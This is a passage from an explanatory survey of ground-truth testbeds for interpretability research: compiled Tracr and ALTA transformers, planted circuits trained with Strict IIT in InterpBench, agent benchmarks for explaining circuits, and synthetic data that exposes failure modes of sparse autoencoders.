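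Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, which in most transformers rescales the residual stream before each component reads it. A common version divides every number by the root mean square of the whole vector. For the vector (3, 4, 0, 0), the root mean square is 2.5, so the first number becomes 1.2. If another component changes the third number to 12, the root mean square rises to 6.5 and the first number becomes 0.46, although no component has written to it. Without extra machinery, this rescaling would distort a variable like `frac_prevs`, whose size carries its meaning.

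These differences cause problems for some methods and can make others look better than they are. Lindner and colleagues warn that a method might succeed on compiled models only because it exploits their tidy dimensions.

### Compression and the loss of the answer key

To make their models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues forced the variables to share dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix *W* that squeezes the residual stream from *D* dimensions to a smaller number *d*. Components write to the smaller stream through *W* and read from it through the transpose of *W*. Training minimised

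loss(*f*(*x*), *f̂*(*x*)) + Σ ‖*h*(*i*) − *ĥ*(*i*)‖²,

where *f* is the compiled model's output, *h*(*i*) is its output at layer *i*, and the hats mark the compressed versions. The second term penalises a compressed model that gets the right answer in a different way.

For `frac_prevs`, six dimensions worked essentially as well as the original 14. Lindner and colleagues examined which variables remained with eight. The ones the program needs (`tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly had their own dimensions, though `tokens:x` and `is_x` overlapped somewhat, presumably because they carry the same information. The positions had overlapping directions, and the tokens "a", "b" and "c" had disappeared. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that keeps the directions in which activations vary most, did not separate the variables this way. People often apply it to trained networks,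 where it could mislead them because activations can vary a lot along a direction without affecting the answer.

The compressed version of `sort_unique` sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the compiled model stayed at around 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the gap to the variable that holds each number's target position. The compiled model uses a separate dimension for each possible position, but the compressed one seems to store the position as a single number.

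The broad algorithm may well be unchanged, since the model still appears to work out target positions and then move the numbers. But the compiler's labels list the original directions that encode each position, so a method that correctly found the new encoding would be scored as wrong. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback, because the labels are no longer exact ground truth. They noticed the problem only by comparing the two models layer by layer, since accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

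Other researchers keep the program and replace the weights. *InterpBench* trains networks to follow a chosen circuit, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) converts compiled models into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained models.

### Who writes the programs

A benchmark needs many models, so Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled *TracrBench*, a set of 121 RASP programs and the transformers compiled from them. The largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters. Because RASP is awkward to write, they first asked a version of GPT-4 to write all the programs. It got 49 right, and they wrote the rest by hand.

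They then used 20 of the programs as examples and tested whether language models could write the other 101. To pass, a program had to run, agree with a handwritten Python function on 1,000 inputs, satisfy Tracr's own checks and compile into a transformer that also agreed with the function. GPT-4-turbo passed 57 of the 101 tasks (56%) when it had all 20 examples and five attempts at each task. It passed 96% when it could write in Python instead. It succeeded mostly on short programs, so its score was 0.29 out of 1 when each task was weighted by its number of RASP operations.

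An incorrect program can still be useful for building testbeds. If a program that should sort a list does something else, Tracr can still compile it, and the resulting mechanism is just as well known. But the failures limit the supply of longer programs that do something recognisable. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend their collection for testing methods but not for developing them, because it is small and its weights are very unlike trained ones.

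The result of 57 out of 101 is now out of date. Thurnherr and Scheurer expected the difficulty to fade as models improved, and by November 2026 researchers were asking language models to do the harder task of writing weights directly. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) replicates such experiments with Claude, which had no special training for the task and in most tests was not allowed to run the network it was working on. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent writes new capabilities into a language model's weights.

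*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) has an agent turn explanations into weights without RASP or a compiler. This could produce far more varied testbeds than Tracr can, but the ground truth is weaker until someone checks that the weights do what the explanation describes. A compiler applies fixed rules, so the link between program and weights holds for every model it makes.

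### Loops and shorter rule lists

Tracr's lookup tables grow quickly because an MLP that combines two categorical variables needs an entry for every pair of values. Thurnherr and Riesen excluded programs with more than two such operations because compiling them could take several minutes. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the tables with rules that cover only the cases where something changes. It also allows loops, which it implements by applying a layer repeatedly with the same weights.

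Their example determines whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. Each position starts with its own bit as its parity, and only the first position is marked done. At each layer, if a position isn't done but its left neighbour is, it replaces its parity with the exclusive or of the two parities and is marked done. The input 1, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1 after one layer and 1, 1, 0 after two. The last value is 0 because the input has two ones.

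The MLP's decision depends on four yes-or-no variables, so a full table would have 16 entries. ALTA needs parity rules for only the two cases in which the parity changes. Shaw and colleagues report that the saving can reach many orders of magnitude with larger variables.

ALTA models are still very different from trained ones. They have no layer normalisation, their selectors are still all-or-nothing, and they can't output probabilities. Shaw and colleagues used them to study what transformers can learn, by training transformers on a program's intermediate values as well as its answers. Sometimes this was enough for the transformer to learn the algorithm, and sometimes the transformer failed to learn it even though suitable weights exist.

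They also prove that if part of a program could be removed without affecting any prediction on the training data, the compiled model has weights that can change freely without affecting those predictions either. Such data therefore can't determine the whole mechanism, even if it includes every intermediate step.

### From weights back to code

Tracr can turn any number of programs into weights, so Thurnherr and Riesen used it to make training data for the reverse task. They compiled about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and trained a transformer to write each program from its weight matrices. On 1,000 new models, the transformer reproduced 26% of the programs exactly, and 73% of its answers behaved the same as the original program.

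The share of mechanisms it recovered probably lies between those figures. Some inexact answers are harmless variants. In one, the decompiler replaced an absolute value with an instruction that turns negative numbers into zero, which makes no difference to a count that is never negative. But matching behaviour is weak evidence of a matching mechanism. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 inputs, while only about 5% had identical code. Two different programs may also compile to the same weights, so a correct answer can be scored as wrong because it differs from the answer key.

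The decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiled, and it was given only Tracr's sparse weights, so its score is very little evidence of whether it could decompile a trained transformer. Thurnherr and Scheurer also criticise random programs for often being hard to decipher and unlike realistic algorithms.

Other methods convert trained transformers into programs. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, describes a method that trains a modified transformer and then automatically converts it into a Python program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) shows how to translate a GPT-2-type transformer into a program in a dialect of RASP with exactly the same behaviour, provided layer normalisation behaves linearly. However, an exact translation, like the 6502's wiring diagram, may be too long to explain anything.

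### General-purpose computers in transformer weights

Tracr builds a separate model for each program. Other researchers have built one transformer that can run many programs, which makes it much more like the 6502. Giannou and colleagues showed in 2023 how to do this with a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result isn't positive. That instruction is enough for any computation. *Can You Train a Computer?*, dimitrisp's first-hand account of the project, stresses that "you can inspect every matrix" and says that the team tested the transformer on programs such as sorting.

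Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, extends the design to 22 instructions in eight layers. A compiler translates a subset of the programming language C into these instructions, and the transformer has run a playable Snake game of 210 instructions and a Sudoku solver of 284. One pass through the layers carries out one instruction:

| Layer | Job |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the next instruction |
| 2 | Decode it and read the numbers it needs |
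| 3 | Follow pointers and search memory |
| 4 | Subtract |
| 5 | Write the result to memory |
| 6 and 7 | Choose the next instruction |
| 8 | Correct small numerical errors |

All 22 instructions use the same subtraction layer, which relies on an exact on-off switch built from two ordinary neurons. The function relu(*t*) equals *t* when *t* is positive and 0 otherwise. For any integer *t*, relu(*t* + 1) − relu(*t*) is 1 if *t* is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. Three such switches compute each bit of the answer. Turkcan checked the subtraction on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

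Loom's weights are the same whichever program it runs, because the program is stored with the data in a large table of numbers. Lesions could therefore mislead researchers as they did on the 6502. For example, damaging the head that searches memory should stop only the programs that search, which could make the head seem specific to those programs. A Tracr model's program is in its weights, so researchers could use the two kinds of model to test whether a method can tell where the program is stored.

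Gradients may also be misleading in Loom. Layer 8 snaps any number within 0.1 of 1 or −1 to exactly 1 or −1. A tiny change to a stored bit therefore vanishes at the end of the step, and the gradient is zero, as on the Atari.

Tzamos (2026) describes a transformer from the company Percepta that runs C programs for millions of steps, at more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor. According to Turkcan, it is an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format, and has only seven layers and a 36-dimensional residual stream. It takes the program as input tokens and writes out each step of the computation, so the program serves much like a prompt.

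Someone could in principle compile an Atari emulator for a machine like this and run Space Invaders inside a transformer. An account of the weights would then explain the interpreter but not the emulator or the game. *Neural GB*, a hackathon project, already runs an unmodified Game Boy game on an emulator whose functional units, such as instruction decoding and arithmetic, are small neural networks. These networks aren't transformers, and its builders trained them and checked each one's output on every possible input. They therefore know what each network computes, though they didn't specify how.

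*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) trained a standard transformer on randomly generated examples to run programs in a small language, MicroPy. The model then predicted every token correctly on human-written programs that were not in its training data. Its task is almost the same as that of Percepta's interpreter, and its behaviour is just as well defined, but its mechanism is unknown. Running the same interpretability method on both would test fairly directly how much it matters that weights are compiled rather than trained.

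### Compiled circuits inside pretrained language models

Recent compilers can also add known circuits to existing language models. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, explains that Tracr's methods fail there partly because layer normalisation can rescale a signal by a factor that varies more than 250-fold. Sah therefore stores a reference value alongside each number. Normalisation multiplies both by the same unknown factor λ, so a circuit can recover the number by computing their ratio, as in 5λ/1λ = 5.

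Sah added circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication to two models with three to four billion weights, without any training. One model scored 99.17% on 1,200 six-digit problems, and the other scored 100%. The circuits made up less than 0.06% of each model's weights.

This removes one of Tracr's unrealistic features, but superposition is still missing. Sah proves that clearing space for a circuit in the existing residual stream would lose information, because the model already uses every direction. So the circuits get new dimensions of their own, which nearly doubles the width of one of the models.

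*LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) compiles a trained network instead of a handwritten program. Earlier work had built a general-purpose processor into the layers of the language model Qwen and used it to run a small story generator, which took about 25,000 Qwen tokens per character of the story. Chawla and Dhiman trained their own generator so that Qwen's layers could perform its calculations directly, using one token per character.

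The restriction comes from Qwen's number format, which can represent every whole number from −256 to 256 exactly, but not all larger ones. Each hidden neuron in the generator therefore outputs only 0 or 1, and training limits the generator's weights so that the sums stay small enough to be exact. The compiled generator produced the same characters as the standalone version in every test run. It predicts text less well than the earlier generator, with 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894 (lower is better).

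Chawla and Dhiman know what every neuron in the compiled generator computes, but they don't know what algorithm it uses to write a story, because its weights came from training. Without knowing the algorithm, they can't mark an explanation of it right or wrong.

Compiled circuits in a real language model could still test whether a method can find a small known mechanism among billions of unexplained weights, but the existing circuits may be too easy to find. The story generator outputs exactly zero on ordinary text, and Qwen's own layers contribute nothing while the generator writes, so comparing activity on ordinary tokens and story tokens would reveal it. Sah's arithmetic circuits never switched on in 11,134 checks on inputs outside their task. A harder test would need a circuit that shares dimensions with the rest of the model and is active at the same time as the rest.

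## Transformers trained to contain a chosen circuit

A compiled transformer runs a program that is known exactly, but its weights look nothing like those of a trained model. To get more natural weights, researchers can instead create a planted circuit by training an ordinary network until its components behave like the parts of that program.

### Making the same swap in a program and a network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced the usual method, interchange intervention training (IIT), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). They developed it in the hope that networks with a sensible internal structure would generalise better, not to build testbeds, and tested this idea on images, navigation commands and pairs of sentences.

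IIT needs a program *P*, a network *N*, and an assignment Π that links each variable *V* in the program to some components of the network. Researchers pick two inputs, a base *b* and a source *s*. They run the program on *b*, but set *V* to the value it would have on *s*. Then they do the same in the network, running it on *b* while overwriting the components Π(*V*) with their activations on *s*. Training penalises any difference between the two outputs:

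loss = Σ Loss(Int(*P*, *b*, *s*, *V*), Int(*N*, *b*, *s*, Π(*V*))),

where Int is the output after the swap and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. The share of swaps after which the program and the network give the same answer is called interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes "*x*₁ and *x*₂", where each input is 0 or 1. It has two hidden units:

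*h*₁ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂.

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right. In the program, one variable holds *x*₁ and the other holds *x*₂.

If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping the first variable gives the program a 1 from the source and a 1 from the base, so it outputs "true". The same swap gives the network *h*₁ = 0.45 and *h*₂ = 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so it outputs "false". The network needs the small amount of *x*₂ in *h*₁ and of *x*₁ in *h*₂ to get past the threshold. The program and the network disagree on 6 of the 32 possible swaps, an accuracy of 81.25%. A single IIT update raised this to 100% without changing the network's output on any ordinary input.

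### Leaks through unassigned components

IIT never swaps a component that has no counterpart in the program, so these components can affect the output without any penalty. *InterpBench* illustrates the problem with a network that computes 3*x* + 2 using three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Here is one way it can happen. Suppose the program stores 3*x* in a variable and then adds 2. The network assigns component A to that variable, leaves B and C unassigned, and computes

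A = 3*x*, B = *x*, C = −*x*, output = A + B + C + 2.

The table shows the output for the base *x* = 1 and the source *x* = 5.

| Component swapped | Correct output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| A | 17 | 17 |
| B | 5 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 1 |
| B and C together | 5 | 5 |

IIT tests only the swap of A, and this network passes for every pair of inputs, so its IIT loss is exactly zero even though B and C also influence the output. If the answer key listed only A, a circuit-discovery method that correctly identified B and C would be marked wrong.

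Geiger and colleagues proved that a loss of zero makes the program a valid abstraction of the network. Rohan Gupta, who implemented the improved method in *InterpBench*, recalls complaining that the models were "leaky". He pointed out that the proof considers only swaps of assigned components. The proof is correct for those swaps, but a testbed needs a broader guarantee.

The improved method, Strict IIT, adds a penalty for leaks. It swaps an unassigned component *U* and requires the network to keep giving the correct answer *y*(*b*) for the base input:

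strictness loss = Σ Loss(*y*(*b*), Int(*N*, *b*, *s*, *U*)).

In the example, this would penalise the outputs of 9 and 1. A third term rewards correct answers without an intervention. Gupta and his colleagues also tried freezing the weights outside the circuit and blocking gradients there, but the strictness loss worked best.

Strict IIT still allows an unassigned component to contribute a constant. For example, a component that always outputs 2 could supply the "+ 2" in 3*x* + 2. Swapping its activation between inputs would change nothing, because it is the same on every input.

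### What InterpBench contains

Of the 86 models in *InterpBench*, 85 are based on compiled programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from Thurnherr and Scheurer's collection. The main evaluation uses 16 of the program-based models, which perform tasks such as counting, removing duplicates and flagging spam keywords.

The trained transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, whereas the compiled ones usually have one or two. Some heads are therefore outside the circuit, and an interpretability method could wrongly identify them as part of it. Each compiled head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the trained model, and each compiled MLP to the MLP in that layer. For `frac_prevs`, the program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", the circuit consists of the first layer's MLP and one of the second layer's heads. Training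 a model usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

The remaining model has a handwritten circuit for indirect object identification, a simpler version of one that researchers had found in GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". One part of the circuit finds the repeated name, a second passes it on, and a third makes every name except the repeated one more likely. Each part occupies a whole layer, so the answer key identifies layers but not individual heads.

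The 86 models are less varied than their number suggests. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) examined the released models and counted 84 based on programs and two versions of the indirect-object model. (*InterpBench* lists the duplicate-removal task among both its 16 main models and its 69 later ones, which may explain why the count is one program short.) One of the 84 is defective, and another 48 have the same circuits as eight models that Tan and colleagues kept. Many of the programs apply a different function, such as a sine, a square or a cube root, to each number separately. These tasks differ, but a method that only has to locate the circuit faces the same problem in each.

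### Checking that the circuit is there

Training of the 16 main models continued until, on a validation set, they agreed with the program after every swap of an assigned component and kept the correct answer after every swap of an unassigned one. Most of the later models score above 99.9% on both checks.

These checks test what the models were optimised for, so other kinds of ablation provide more independent evidence. *InterpBench* measures how often the answer changes when a single component's activation is replaced by its average or by zero. For tasks with a numerical answer, a change counts if it is at least 0.05. The table shows five of the 16 models. The middle two columns give the largest effect of any one component outside the circuit.

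| Task | Swap or average | Zero | Accuracy with everything outside the circuit set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tokens that are "x" | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing brackets | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| Copy the input | 1% | 0% | 63% |
| Extract unique tokens | 4% | 11% | 89% |
| Flag spam keywords | 0% | 10% | 100% |

Swaps and averages separate the circuit from the rest of the model well. In all 16 models, the typical component outside the circuit has no effect, while components inside it usually have a large one. Models trained with ordinary IIT don't show this separation, because many of their unassigned components affect the output. In one odd case among the Strict IIT models, the circuit for copying the input seems to have two components, one of which has no effect when swapped. A method that reasonably left that component out would get a lower score.

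Setting components to zero doesn't cleanly separate the circuit from the rest of the model. In half of the 16 models, zeroing a single component outside the circuit can change more than 1% of the answers. In the bracket model, zeroing a typical outside component changes 75% of the answers. In the spam model, zeroing the circuit has no effect, but zeroing something outside it does.

*InterpBench* acknowledges that its circuits may not be "entirely true", but also notes that researchers widely consider zero ablation unreliable. Both explanations could hold if some components outside the circuit output constants. Replacing a constant 2 with its average leaves it unchanged, but replacing it with zero changes the output, and later components may rely on that constant. Most of the outside components with large effects do have small activations that vary little, but a few do not, and their role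 remains unclear.

If constants are the main cause, the answer key is right about which components carry information that differs between inputs, but it leaves out some components the model needs to work. A circuit-discovery method based on zero ablation might then be marked wrong for finding a component that the model depends on.

In the table's last column, which is the usual test of faithfulness, the supposedly true circuit for `frac_prevs` scores 0%. This is harder to explain. Constants are unlikely to be the reason, because averaging preserves them. The components outside the circuit probably make small, varying contributions that rarely move the answer by 0.05 individually but always do together. Accuracy rises to 29% with a tolerance of 0.1 and to 84% with 0.25, but an error of 0.25 is large when the correct answers are fractions between 0 and 1.

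*InterpBench* suggests that overwriting many components at once pushes the model into states it never normally reaches, and expects realistic models to have the same problem. If so, even a correct circuit can get a low faithfulness score, which makes a low score weak evidence against a proposed circuit. The answer key may instead be incomplete, and these results can't show which explanation is right. The problem is much smaller for classification tasks, because a small error rarely changes which category scores highest.

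### How natural the weights are

*InterpBench* tests whether Strict IIT produces realistic weights by comparing histograms of the weights in three versions of the `frac_prevs` model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, is 6.87 between the ordinarily trained model and the compiled one, but only 0.16 between the ordinarily trained model and the Strict IIT one.

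This shows that the planted model lacks the compiled model's huge number of zeros, but it's limited evidence of realism because a histogram ignores how the weights are arranged. Shuffling a network's weights would destroy whatever it had learned and leave the histogram unchanged. The measure also doesn't show whether a circuit leaks, since a model trained with ordinary IIT has an even closer histogram, with a divergence of 0.12. *InterpBench* also compares the results of a circuit-discovery method on planted and ordinarily trained models, which is a more relevant test.

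*InterpBench* acknowledges that its models are far smaller than language models and that each performs only one task. The largest model in Tan and colleagues' test set has 1,520 connections between components, and many of the models have only 110. *InterpBench* did not evaluate sparse autoencoders because its models have too few features for such autoencoders to be useful.

### Several circuits in one model

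In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso tried to make models with planted circuits more like language models by training several circuits into one transformer. The circuits use separate attention heads but share an MLP. Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped the MLP's neurons would become polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Such a model could test whether a sparse autoencoder separates the tasks again.

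The researchers wrote four small programs. One checks whether brackets balance, one compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and two remove different kinds of repeated letters. A combined program runs whichever of these they choose and uses a label at the start of the input to select which answer to output. An extra attention head in the transformer is meant to read the label.

When a network handles several tasks, a swap can give a program a token it has no rule for. For example, swapping the label from a bracket task into an input of letters gives the bracket program the letter "c". Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random valid ones. Random strings of brackets almost never balance, so a network trained on them could be right about 99% of the time by always answering "unbalanced", and most swaps would not change the correct answer. Anders and Garriga-Alonso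 therefore built a data set with many balanced strings and several kinds of unbalanced ones.

They also changed which components Strict IIT swaps. The original version swaps one unassigned component at a time, and Anders suspected that this lets components back each other up. Two spare heads might both copy the circuit's work, while a later MLP discards whichever output doesn't match. The new version swaps each unassigned component with 50% probability. Swapping them all together would not be a good alternative because their effects can cancel out, as B and C do in the earlier example when both come from the same input. *InterpBench* adopted random subsets for its 69 later models, but the ablation results in the table above come from models trained the original way.

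Anders and Garriga-Alonso did not get as far as checking whether the neurons were polysemantic or training sparse autoencoders on them. Tasks that share an MLP don't necessarily share neurons, since training could give each task its own. The two researchers also point out that if a sparse autoencoder failed the proposed test by not finding the planted tasks, the autoencoder might have missed them, or Strict IIT might not have planted them as intended. Researchers would have to rule out the second explanation by other means.

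They reviewed the *InterpBench* models then available and found that some did not work as intended and others were "pure memorization". They considered five the most robust. The five include the `frac_prevs` and bracket models, which did worst when everything outside the circuit was set to its average.

### Whether planting circuits can scale

Gupta has since concluded that the approach doesn't scale, and calls the work elegant but "completely useless". One reason is the number of possible swaps. A model with 20 unassigned components has more than a million subsets that might jointly leak, and a large language model has far more components. Random sampling avoids testing every subset but may miss rare combinations. Realistic models would also need features that overlap across components, which researchers would have to plant deliberately.

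Training is unreliable even for small models. Tan and colleagues tried to plant circuits for 30 more of Thurnherr and Scheurer's programs and succeeded with eight. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. The success rate probably reflects the effort spent on each model as well as the method, since the results of Strict IIT depend heavily on the task and the weight given to the strictness loss.

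Gupta's verdict seems too harsh, because small planted models have been useful. Tan and colleagues used the models' answer keys as training data, much as Wang and Kording used perturbations of the 6502. They trained a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph, to predict which connections belong to a circuit. They used 25 models for training and 16 others for testing, and kept closely related models on the same side of the split. The network's median AUROC was 0.946, and 0.926 when it could not pass information between connections. But another method they adapted scored 0.950 without answer keys, so it's not yet clear that learning from planted circuits gives an advantage.

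### Asking language models to explain the circuits

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can explain what each part of a circuit does once the circuit has been found. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, gives an AI agent one of the 84 program-based models, the location of its circuit, and five examples of inputs and outputs. The agent has to describe each component and work out the overall task.

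Planted circuits are useful for these tests because an agent can't have read about them. Khan and colleagues left out the indirect-object circuit because it is famous. They traced each of the 163 components in the other circuits back to a variable in the source program, briefly described what the component does, and gave it one of five role tags.

| Role | What the component does | Type | Number |
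|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a yes-or-no property | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example by counting | Attention head | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

The agent works on one component at a time, using a procedure called HyVE. It writes code to observe the component, proposes a hypothesis, and tests it by intervening on the model. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another, up to three in total. It doesn't see the list of roles until it has finished every component.

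Two language models graded the written descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade for each one. These grades agreed well with those of two human judges on a sample.

| Model | Correct role tags | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct descriptions of the task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
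| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role-tag scores overstate the agents' ability, because labeling every MLP a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would be right 64% of the time. Qwen barely beats this baseline, and the best agent beats it by 15 points. Describing the components is a harder test, and no agent's descriptions were much better than partially correct on average.

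The agents' hypotheses were rarely the problem. On a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini nearly always followed from what the agent had observed. Qwen more often added details that its observations did not support. The agents had more trouble testing their hypotheses, for three main reasons:

- **Incomplete tests.** Some experiments checked only part of the hypothesis. One agent, for example, proposed that an MLP detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens, but its planned test ignored the part about earlier tokens.
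- **Code errors.** Agents confused the dimensions of arrays, misused software libraries, or forgot that each input begins with a marker token. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments but often couldn't run them.
- **Unresolved hypotheses.** Some components still had no supported explanation after three attempts, so the agent kept its latest guess.

Newer models have replaced all four, and would probably make fewer coding mistakes. Incomplete tests are more interesting because human researchers run them too. In `frac_prevs`, an agent correctly wrote that the attention head computes a running fraction, but added that it attends more to tokens that are "x". The agent planned to test its description by ablating the head, which would show that the head matters but not where it attends. The judges marked the description partially correct because the head should attend equally to every position so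 far.

That last judgement relies on the source program, which is not a fully reliable standard because strict IIT constrains what a head passes on but not how it attends. Suppose the head gave each "x" 1.2 times as much weight as other tokens. When half of the tokens are "x", it would compute 1.2/2.2, or about 0.545 instead of 0.5, which is within the tolerance of 0.05. The agent may well have been wrong about this head, but checking that requires looking at the trained head's attention rather than the program.

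A correct task description is also weak evidence that an agent understood the circuit, because the agent can often guess the task from the examples. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the models to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code described the task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same underlying language model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it never loaded the network.

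Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a trained model, Llama-3-8B, using ten components involved in adding three numbers. Claude described eight correctly and two partially correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partially right. Gemini, which had narrowly written the best descriptions of planted circuits, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook activity that correlated with the answer for a cause of the answer. The researchers had deliberately included some decoys whose activity correlated strongly with the answer but had little causal effect on it. The reference descriptions came from the researchers' own interventions on Llama, so they are careful human analysis rather than ground truth.

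## Tests of feature-finding methods with known features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need their own testbeds because models with planted circuits have too few features and compiled transformers have no superposition to undo. Researchers can instead either generate artificial activations from a list of features they chose, or train a network on a game and use the game's state as labels.

### Why an accurate reconstruction can use the wrong features

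An SAE's encoder computes the coefficients *z*, and its decoder uses them to reconstruct the activation vector *h* from the dictionary *D*:

*z* = relu(*Eh* + *b*), *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*.

A latent is one coefficient and its direction. The standard loss, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ |*z*(*i*)|, adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error. Neither term measures whether the latents match the features that produced *h*. Researchers hope that the sparsest accurate description is also the true one. Many newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the *k* largest coefficients on every input, while BatchTopK keeps an average of *k* per input across a batch.

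If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is allowed too few active latents, the true features no longer give the best reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 correlated features, about 11 of which were active at a time. They built an SAE by hand with the true features as its directions. When limited to five active latents, it had a mean squared error of 4.88. An SAE trained under the same limit reached 2.73 by mixing correlated features together. When the limit was raised to 11, the trained SAE recovered the true features.

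They also prove that when the limit is below the true number, the correct SAE is not even a local minimum of the error, so training that starts from the correct SAE moves away from it. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents. In this experiment, they would reject the correct SAE if they relied on that plot.

### One latent for two features, and a split in the wrong place

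A small case shows why mixing pays. Suppose feature A occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with feature B on another 10%, and B never occurs alone. Both are unit vectors at right angles. The SAE has a single latent, which reads and writes along the direction cos *θ* A + sin *θ* B. Its expected squared error is

0.3 sin² *θ* + 0.1 (1 − sin 2*θ*).

A latent that tracks only A has *θ* = 0 and an error of 0.1. The error reaches its minimum of 0.07 when tan 2*θ* = 2/3, or *θ* ≈ 17°. The best direction is therefore about 0.96A + 0.29B, a mix of the two features.

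*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) plotted the loss for these probabilities and found the same kind of minimum, which a sparsity penalty did not remove. In trained SAEs with a single latent, the latent did not mix the features when they were independent, but it included a negative amount of the second feature when they were negatively correlated.

A second latent would fix this case, but a wider SAE can fail in another way. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave an SAE four latents for four features, one of which (B) occurred only when another (A) did. When A and B occur together, a correct SAE represents them with two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2. The trained SAE learned one latent that fired for A without B and another that pointed along A + B, so it could reconstruct the pair equally well with a single coefficient of √2,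 for a penalty of about 1.41.

The same thing happened in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead and carried the information about the first letter. When the researchers removed the S direction from that latent, ablating the latent no longer had much effect on the model's answer. Someone who had labelled the first latent from its strongest examples would have missed the gap. Widening an SAE reduces merging but worsens this kind of absorption, so changing the width can't fix both.

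### A benchmark with 16,384 features

These toy cases have at most 50 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, scaled the approach up to 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They drew the feature directions *d*(*i*) at random once and pushed them slightly apart. Each artificial activation then takes four steps to generate:

1. Draw a correlated random number for every feature. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set to give each feature its own frequency, from 40% of samples down to 0.05%.
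2. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. A child can fire only if its parent does, and only one child of each parent can fire at a time, much as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.
3. Choose a strength *c*(*i*) for each feature that fires.
4. Add everything up: *h* = Σ *c*(*i*) *d*(*i*) + a constant vector.

About 34 features fire in each sample. The SAE receives only *h*, but the researchers can check its latents against the true directions and the true firings. For the firings they use F1, which combines precision (the fraction of a latent's firings that match the feature's) and recall (the fraction of the feature's firings that the latent detects) into a score between 0 and 1.

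Matryoshka SAEs, which also train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input by itself, had the best F1, about 0.88, but reconstructed the data poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but matched the true features badly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data even better and matched the features even worse, apparently because they used chance overlaps between directions.

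Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained nearly all the information that the SAEs missed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the failure comes from the SAEs rather than from the assumption that features are linear directions, which is true here by construction. This is convincing, although some mixing was to be expected because the SAEs had only 4,096 latents. The researchers chose this width because SAEs for language models probably have too few latents as well.

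### Recovered features beside reconstruction quality

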